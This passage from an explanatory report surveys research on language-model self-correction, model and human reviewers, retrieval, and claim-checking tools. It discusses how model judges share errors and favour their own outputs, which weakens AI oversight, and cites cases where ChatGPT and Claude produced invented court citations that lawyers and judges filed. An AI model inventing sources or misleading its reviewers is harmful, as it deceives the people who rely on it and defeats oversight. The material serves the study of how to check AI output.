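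Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the mistake. That is reasonable for problems like these, in which the question contains everything needed to redo a step. However, the mistake's location was a hint from an oracle, since it revealed that a particular step was wrong. Even with that hint, most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. GPT-4o likewise failed to restore most of the marked scientific terms in the ReFACT test.

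Checking every step separately also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects a good step 5 percent of the time, a flawless solution with 12 steps has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Tyen and colleagues found that more elaborate checking made the models worse at recognising solutions without mistakes.

### Checking without looking at the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to keep the draft from influencing the review. Their method has four steps:

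1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers each question separately, without seeing the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

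The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. When it listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17 percent of the names were right, but it answered about 70 percent of the separate checking questions correctly. In biographies, the method raised the share of supported facts from 56 to 71 percent and reduced the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. The average number of wrong facts per biography therefore fell from about 7 to 3.5, while the number of correct facts fell by about 0.5.

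Hiding the draft raised the share of supported facts from 61 percent, when the model could see the draft while answering the questions, to 64 percent, when it answered each question separately. Explicitly comparing each answer with the draft accounted for the rest of the gain. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because the model tended to agree with any claim in a yes-or-no question.

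This is good evidence that a model's check can be partly independent of its draft. But the method can't add knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that, without outside data, the method may confirm a wrong answer. Separate questions also don't reveal the contradiction about Emil, so the last step has to catch it.

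### Does it matter who wrote the mistake?

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes in two places. In one version, the user asked for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already said 3. In the other, the user's own message contained the wrong answer. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after its own mistake}}{\text{accuracy after the user's mistake}}.$$

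On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2 percent of the time when the mistake was in the user's message, but only 1.9 percent of the time when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was about 97 percent. The average blind spot for 14 models without a reasoning stage was 64.5 percent.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89 percent and raised average accuracy on the mathematics problems from 18 to 80 percent. The blind spot may arise partly because the model could stop after its own reply, which already looked finished, but had to write a new reply when the mistake was in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the mistake from the effect of where it appeared in the conversation. Every test item contained a mistake,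 so the results don't show how many right answers the model would change to wrong ones after "Wait".

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, come closer to separating these explanations. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and always asked the model to audit its work. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word, labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the mistake when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It did so in 60 percent of cases when the claim also appeared as a user's message and in 87 percent when it also appeared as a memory. Repeating the claim under a different label significantly increased the rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating it inside the model's own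 reasoning barely helped.

These figures count how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, and the new labels didn't significantly change their final answers. The researchers also tested only 30 problems per combination, chosen because the model had failed to correct itself on them. And someone has to know which claim is false before relabeling it.

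A different label can also make a model accept more false claims. In a related experiment, a model normally accepted a false claim from its memory about 3 percent of the time, but it did so 70 percent of the time when instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

### What newer tests found

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that use only the model with methods that also use outside tools, such as a search engine. On questions that require combining several facts, Reflexion lowered average accuracy by 11 points without tools and raised it by 7 with them. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Self-Refine gained 22 points without tools, more than any method that used them.

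The gain on GPQA is less impressive than it looks. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, but the models averaged only 18.6 percent before the reviews. They could probably have given better first answers. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with Self-Refine's word task.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) studied how the benefit depends on the task. One of their tests was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only takes going through the conditions. They also used BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions. The table gives percentages for SAT and the multiple-choice parts of the other two. The shares fixed and spoiled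 are calculated from the published results.

| Model and test | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0 | 34.5 | 20 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0 | 42.8 | 11 | 8 |
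| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 | 20.0 | 17 | 63 |

On SAT, reviews removed about two thirds of the errors on average across five models. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are much weaker evidence of self-correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77 percent of its right answers on that exam, and its accuracy still rose slightly because it had few right answers to lose. Its second attempt seems to have been closer to a new guess than to a correction. A model that started at 80 percent accuracy, and abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, would have fallen below 21 percent.

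The SAT results are also evidence against Subbarao Kambhampati's view that a language model should not benefit when a problem is easier to check than to solve. His group tested self-criticism in 2023. Chen and colleagues describe the gains in that and similar work, without an outside grader, as limited and inconsistent, but newer models evidently can use an easy check.

Reviewing its own answer can make a model less accurate. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. The model solved 85 percent of the puzzles at first, but only 52 percent after a Self-Refine review, which fixed a third of its wrong answers and spoiled about 45 percent of its right ones. When the researchers instead had the model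 restate the problem and its constraints before trying again, it solved 86 percent. It seems to matter whether the review makes the model do the check or only prompts it to find fault.

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar tendency in the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Stav and colleagues found that it changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell.

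### Training a model to correct itself

Ordinary training examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in post-training datasets. The median example in the ordinary datasets contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170. People who write example answers usually submit polished ones, and people who rate answers prefer polished ones.

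Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning datasets reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of the examples were not about mathematics, but the model also improved on mathematics problems. It had therefore mostly learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts about mathematics.

SCoRe, a method that Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a problem and then revises its attempt, and training rewards it for right answers. Rewarding correctness alone isn't enough, because the model can get that reward by giving its best answer first and then changing nothing. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus when a revision corrects a wrong answer and a penalty when it makes a right answer wrong. This encourages a higher $f$ and a lower $s$ in the formula.

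Reasoning models learn to correct themselves within a single chain of thought. During training, the model makes many attempts at each problem, and the attempts that end in a right answer become more likely. An attempt that recovers from a mistake earns the same reward as one with no mistakes, so the model learns to recover more often without anyone having to mark the individual mistakes. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

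Both kinds of training need a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, such as an answer key or a program that tests it. Using such an oracle is legitimate here because it is used only during training, and the model must work without it afterwards. But as Tyen and colleagues note, a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. Rewarding the final answer would then reinforce the faulty step too.

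### Lack of knowledge, commitment or lack of training?

The experiments with planted mistakes show that models can be committed to their own text, since they responded differently to the same words when the label changed. But a planted mistake may be easier to recognise than one the model would make itself. Tsui also showed models with 7 or 8 billion weights their own mistakes, labelled as the user's, and they corrected only 4 to 11 percent of them. Commitment explains at least that share of these failures, and the rest may come from a lack of knowledge or skill.

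Other results point to a lack of skill. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the mistake in students' solutions even when given a correct solution. The models hadn't written the students' solutions and had the right answer, so neither commitment to their own text nor a missing fact can explain the failure. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models their wrong solutions together with the right answer and asked them to write themselves a hint without revealing the answer. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and longer hints tended to help less.

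Training can make a model better at finding mistakes, even in kinds of problem it wasn't trained on. Tyen and colleagues trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, each time leaving out the kind of problem they would test it on. On four of the five tasks, it did better than a much larger version without this training. On swapped objects, for example, it found the mistake 38 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the larger version. That was still too inaccurate to make corrections worthwhile.

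A lack of training in reviewing their own answers is therefore the best explanation for much of models' failure to correct mistakes in reasoning. Their tendency to stick to what they have written seems to result largely from how they were trained. Small models also can't explain what went wrong. For mistakes about facts, the main obstacle is often that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which practice at reviewing can't supply.

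## Can a second model or a human reviewer supply the missing check?

Unlike a model checking its own draft, a second reviewer has no earlier text to stay consistent with, and may know things the writer doesn't. Smith and colleagues, who compared language models to the brain's left hemisphere working alone, hoped that human overseers and other models could help. But a second reviewer can still make the same mistakes as the writer.

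### Three reviewers and a hundred false claims

Suppose a document contains 100 false claims, and each of three reviewers misses 20 percent of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular claim is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so about one false claim gets through. If all three miss exactly the same claims, 20 get through, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

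Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of the false claims, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $m=0.2$, two reviewers let through 4 of the 100 claims if $\rho$ is 0, 12 if it is 0.5, and 20 if it is 1.

These figures assume that a single objection stops a claim, a rule that also rejects more true claims. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims, three independent reviewers will together reject about 14 percent. A majority vote would reject less than 1 percent of true claims but let through about 10 of the 100 false ones.

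### How often do models err together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picking. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and differed in design.

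Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But the reason for the agreement makes little difference to someone who uses one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues graded models by a judge model's answers, mistakes that the judge shared counted as correct. The judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself. It also underrated better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

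Two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90 percent of the time, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance. Researchers therefore measure how far the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, $\kappa$ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

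Later studies tested panels of models as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

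Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

Some of these errors may reflect different labeling conventions, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people and the models used the label "contradiction" too often. But the effective number was still only 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the right choice doesn't depend on a vote.

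The correlation was even higher among newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, which means that when one makes a mistake, another has roughly a 60 percent chance of making it too, compared with 8 percent if their errors were unrelated.

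This figure may not apply to facts such as birthdays. In Davidson and colleagues' test on past share prices, the rate of shared errors was much closer to chance, so anyone who relies on a second model needs to measure how often the two models make the same errors on material similar to what they want checked.

A model built for judging may also make the same mistakes as a language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a decision model called Jev. On 82 of 83 items where Jev confidently disagreed with the answer key, a jury of three language models reached the same verdict as Jev. Some of those verdicts may have been right, though, because when every judge disagrees with the key, the key itself may be wrong.

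### Do models favour their own answers?

A model may also favour its own work when judging it against a rival's. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which leading models recognised their own text and preferred it, and further training strengthened both tendencies. This preference can be justified, since a good model may have written the better answer. Later researchers therefore compared the judge's choices with human ratings or with the verdicts of models that had written neither answer.

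The bias varies greatly in size. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found biases from −38 to +90 percent, so some models underrated their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own output. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured one another in nine of twelve pairings.

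Using a model from a different company doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama had scored 51 percent. This could happen because a judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is marking, even if it has no preference for familiar text.

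### Debate against a simple vote

In a multi-model debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a program takes a majority vote. Debate often beats a single answer, but it uses more computation, so the fair comparison is with a vote among the same number of separate answers. That vote beat debate in the 2023 test by Huang and colleagues.

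Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) repeated the comparison with 23 open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They had three copies of a model debate for three rounds, producing nine responses, and compared the result with nine separate responses from the same model. The table shows the average percentage of right answers or, for the biographies, of supported claims.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine separate answers |
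|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each model reread the others' answers. The discussion corrected more answers than it made wrong, but nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Even when the three models were different, debate did about one percentage point worse than a vote among the same models.

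Ferreira and colleagues chose fairly small models because the leading ones already score too well on these tests to show an improvement. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit for leading models on harder problems. There are exceptions even among older models. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to work out product attributes that a listing only implied. With ten model calls for each method, debate scored 87.9 percent and a majority vote scored 86.7 percent.

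Some failures of debate are technical. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts had silently exceeded the amount of text some models could read, and fixing this removed debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting. Other failures seem to come from models agreeing too readily. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights reliably became confident in false claims after discussing them. Their confidence rose about equally for true and false claims, so they were agreeing with one another instead of weighing evidence. Groups of Llama, Mistral or Gemma-2 models resisted the false claims but still accepted the true ones.

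A stricter division of roles might prevent easy agreement. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure that they call a Tribunal on 300 real-world claims, giving every method the same evidence:

1. An "advocate" quotes passages that support or refute the claim.
2. A "challenger", which doesn't see the advocate's reply, quotes counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
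3. A program checks that the quotations are genuine.
4. An "auditor" judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing what the other roles said it proved.
5. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains.

A single judge, a model with 9 billion weights, judged 186 claims correctly. A vote among five readings by the same model got 196 right, and the Tribunal got 164 using about as much computation as the vote. The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims. When it did give a verdict, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the single judge's definite verdicts. Using the Tribunal's verdict where there was one, and the single judge's otherwise, gave 195 correct answers, so adding the extra roles helped about as much as adding four more readings.

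Replacing the auditor with a model from another family didn't make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable or its errors more independent of the single judge's. In an earlier trial where the same model filled every role, all 22 of the Tribunal's wrong verdicts were on claims the single judge also got wrong, so dividing the work into roles hadn't added different information.

Training can correct some faults in a reviewer. Pavlíček and colleagues describe DebateCV, a fact-checking system in which an untrained moderator tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive. Training it on artificial debates corrected this by making it more willing to use the evidence, but couldn't supply any evidence that was missing.

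### People who check AI answers

People learn from different experiences than models do, so their errors may overlap less. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the sentence tests, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority view of the same group of people defined the right answers.

A person who reads a model's explanation first may lose some of that independence. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a convincing but wrong explanation judged claims less accurately than people who saw no explanation. Giving people retrieved passages instead was safer. In another experiment, fact checks written by a language model didn't help readers tell true headlines from false ones, and even an "unsure" verdict affected their judgement.

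This is over-reliance: accepting an AI answer that one would have rejected, or at least questioned, without the AI. A reviewer who relies on the model's explanation is no longer checking the claim separately. The passages are safer, probably because they let the reader form a view from the evidence. These experiments don't show whether experts would be better at resisting a wrong explanation, but lawyers have provided a large, uncontrolled test of whether expertise helps.

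### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, they stood by the citations when the court and the opposing side questioned them. They submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

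Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

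The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent months. In December 2025 the total was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 gives only 2,102, so he has probably found more than 200 older cases since then.

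The database can't show how often lawyers miss an invented citation, because nobody knows how many they catch before filing. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. But the count is also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many invented citations probably go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most state trial court decisions are hard to find.

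The lawyers knew how to look up a case, but their failures show that legal knowledge alone isn't enough to spot a fake one. No lawyer knows every past decision, Charlotin told AFP in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so the only way to know whether a citation is real is to check it. Expertise may even make a well-formatted fake more convincing, since it looks like the thousands of real citations the lawyer has seen.

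A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows the difference between a human reviewer and a model. A law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented in the filing. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI.

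Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to people who didn't exist. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and in October 2026 an appeals court assigned the case to another judge. An Oklahoma judge has also admitted issuing a ruling with two citations that ChatGPT invented.

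Checking whether a cited court decision exists catches only the simplest kind of error. Hicks points out that a real decision may not support the argument, which only a careful reading will show, or that a later court may have overturned it. An AI-written document can also concede a point the client needed, and spotting that takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Expertise matters a great deal for catching these errors, but only after someone has looked up the decisions.

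### When does a reviewer add information?

A reviewer has the clearest advantage when working from different evidence than the model used, such as the parish register in the case of Hedda Varnholt's birthday. Model reviewers can get such evidence through search or formal tools, which is why reviewers with those tools are a separate remedy. Ferreira and colleagues note that debate has had its clearest successes when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In those cases, the debate can give the judge new facts.

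A reviewer with different training can also help, but it needs skill as well as different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. A panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent, because the small models made so many more mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite a test of fifteen models in which those better at solving a problem were also better at reviewing answers to it, and errors in stronger models' answers were much harder to detect. A weak reviewer may therefore miss most of a strong model's mistakes even if its own errors are independent.

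People need time and a reason to look things up. Charlotin's data suggest that time pressure contributes to lawyers' failures to check. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. An opposing lawyer has a much stronger reason to check, because discrediting a citation may help win the case.

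Better models could weaken the motive to check. If one citation in ten is false, a lawyer who looks up ten will probably find a false one and keep checking. If one in a thousand is false, the lawyer could look up several hundred without finding a false one, and may stop before reaching it.

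## How much do documents, programs and proof checkers help?

Software can look up every citation, while a lawyer who has already looked up several hundred real ones may stop checking. It can also give a model the relevant sources before the model writes. If an answer has to follow fixed rules, as in arithmetic or programming, a program can test it without a source. A model that only reviews its own draft has none of this information.

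### Answering from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the question before the model answers. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.
2. When somebody asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages with the closest embeddings.
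3. It adds those passages to the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes an answer, often with citations.

With web search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and can search again before answering. If Hedda Varnholt's parish register were online, the model could copy the birthday instead of guessing, and the 1 in 365 limit would no longer apply.

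Each step can go wrong. The search may find nothing relevant, for example if the register isn't online and the obituary gives no date of birth. The model should then say that it found no date, but it may invent one. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested for this in August 2026 with 204 questions about figures that weren't in the target document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4. The best models therefore rarely invent a missing figure, although a model that always replied "not found" would also do well on such questions.

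The search may also find a bad source. Alansari and Luqman warn that retrieval-based checks are extremely sensitive to document quality, and that retrieved sources may conflict. If three genealogy sites have copied 14 March from one another, their agreement is no better evidence than a single site.

A good source doesn't help if the model misreads it. One model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as evidence that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. But the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. A model may also read the source correctly and still answer from what it learned in training. It's hard to tell from the answer alone which failure occurred. For example, Google's AI Overviews wrongly called Harry Shearer British, and either failure could have been the cause.

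Google's FACTS benchmark tests models with and without outside information. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

The columns come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how much search helps. But the gap between the best and worst of these models is 46 points when they answer from memory and 11 when they can search, which suggests that search makes up for much of what a model hasn't retained. The last column shows that having the right document doesn't guarantee a faithful answer.

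### Real sources, unsupported claims

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer conversations. It used 950 opening questions, 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another model wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation had three questions and three answers. The model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims.

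For the first three subjects, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer in 100 conversations. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist, if the details of the citation were wrong, or if the source didn't support the claim. For programming, they counted the share of answers that used at least one nonexistent package, function or option. The table shows the hallucination rates of two leading models of the time, in percent:

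| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from about 60 to 30 percent. That average combines subjects where the researchers judged each claim with subjects where they judged whole answers. In the three subjects judged by claim, the rate fell from 71 to 31 percent. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases.

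Search was better at eliminating invented references than at ensuring that real ones supported the claims. On the research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference fell by 82 percent, from 38.6 to 7.0 percent. The share whose content the source didn't support fell by 65 percent, from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. Unsupported content fell by more percentage points (54 against 32), but it had started much higher.

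These two shares overlap, because an invented paper can't support anything. Subtracting the bad references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. Out of every 100 claims about research papers, the results were:

| Model | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
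| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the bad references but hardly changed how many claims cited a real paper that didn't support them. These claims are more troublesome for a reader, who can look up the paper, find that it exists and wrongly conclude that the claim is sound.

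The difference makes sense because a search result normally includes a title and a link, which the model only has to copy. To get the content right, it has to open the source and read the relevant part. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they could find the right paper and still have to guess at its details. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's memory is also more reliable for titles than for details, because titles appear on many web pages while the details usually appear only in the full text.

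GPT-5.2 was less likely than Opus to have support for what it wrote. Much of the difference is probably because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus cited more encyclopedias.

Later in the conversation, models also repeated between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references from their first answers. Hallucinations became more common with each turn on the subjects that needed citations, but less common in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

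Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search had already scored 95.1 percent on SimpleQA, close to the maximum, since about 3 percent of the test's own answers may be wrong. So a search would probably answer a short question about Varnholt's birthday if the date were online. Long, detailed answers are harder, though models newer than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 may do better, especially if they can open PDFs. Fan and colleagues think obscure facts are a harder problem to fix than unsupported detail, because new obscure facts keep appearing.

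### Checking an answer claim by claim

Software can also look for evidence after the model has answered. SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, does this in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, such as "Hedda Varnholt was born on 14 March 1931".
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query, up to five times.
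3. It decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE reads only the short extracts in search results, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is further down the web page. Fan and colleagues built a checker that downloads whole pages and PDFs, picks out the most relevant passages and stops searching once it has enough evidence.

To test the new checker, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours judging more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The new checker agreed with their joint verdict 87.9 percent of the time, and SAFE did so 81.8 percent of the time. Both were better at judging whether the reference was right, at 97 and 94 percent.

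A checker this accurate is useful but would make many mistakes in a long document. If 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, and the checker is wrong about 12 percent of both supported and unsupported claims, it will catch about 26 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 8 of the supported ones. Roughly a quarter of its warnings will be false alarms. The HalluHard results come from this checker, so they call for the same caution.

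The checker's evidence comes from outside the model that wrote the answer, which makes the checker independent in one important way. But a language model, GPT-5-mini, reads that evidence and may misread it in the same way as the model that wrote the answer.

Splitting an answer into claims also removes context. Fan and colleagues judged programming answers whole because a function that appears nowhere on the web may be defined in the answer itself. In Varnholt's biography, separate searches for "was an only child" and "had a younger brother called Emil" might each find nothing. A checker would then mark both claims unsupported but miss the contradiction between them.

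An unsupported claim may still be true, as with Varnholt's medal. If the only record of her birth is in an undigitised parish register, the checker would mark both 14 March and the correct date, 9 November, as unsupported.

### Checks that run a program

Running a program can check an answer by computing the result rather than estimating how likely the answer is. If a model gives 87 × 99 as a factorisation of 8,633, a calculator shows that the product is 8,613, so a plausible mistake has no better chance of passing than an absurd one.

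Running code can also expose invented functions. Fan and colleagues give the example of `pandas.read_jsonl`, which looks like a function from pandas, a popular library for handling data, but doesn't exist. A reader might accept the name because it sounds right, but Python would stop with an error when it reached that line. Running the code could therefore catch many of the inventions that HalluHard counted, including those that Opus continued to make with web search.

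Code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, so programmers write tests that compare its output with the right result. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* describes a TypeScript compiler (a program that translates code into another form) that Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote in the programming language Rust. The new version has 1.3 million lines and passes all 181,711 tests ported from the existing software. Theo Browne, the developer who published it in October 2026, never read the code.

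Passing so many tests is much better evidence than Claude's own opinion of its code would be. But tests cover only the cases somebody included, so they can't show that the compiler handles every other program correctly.

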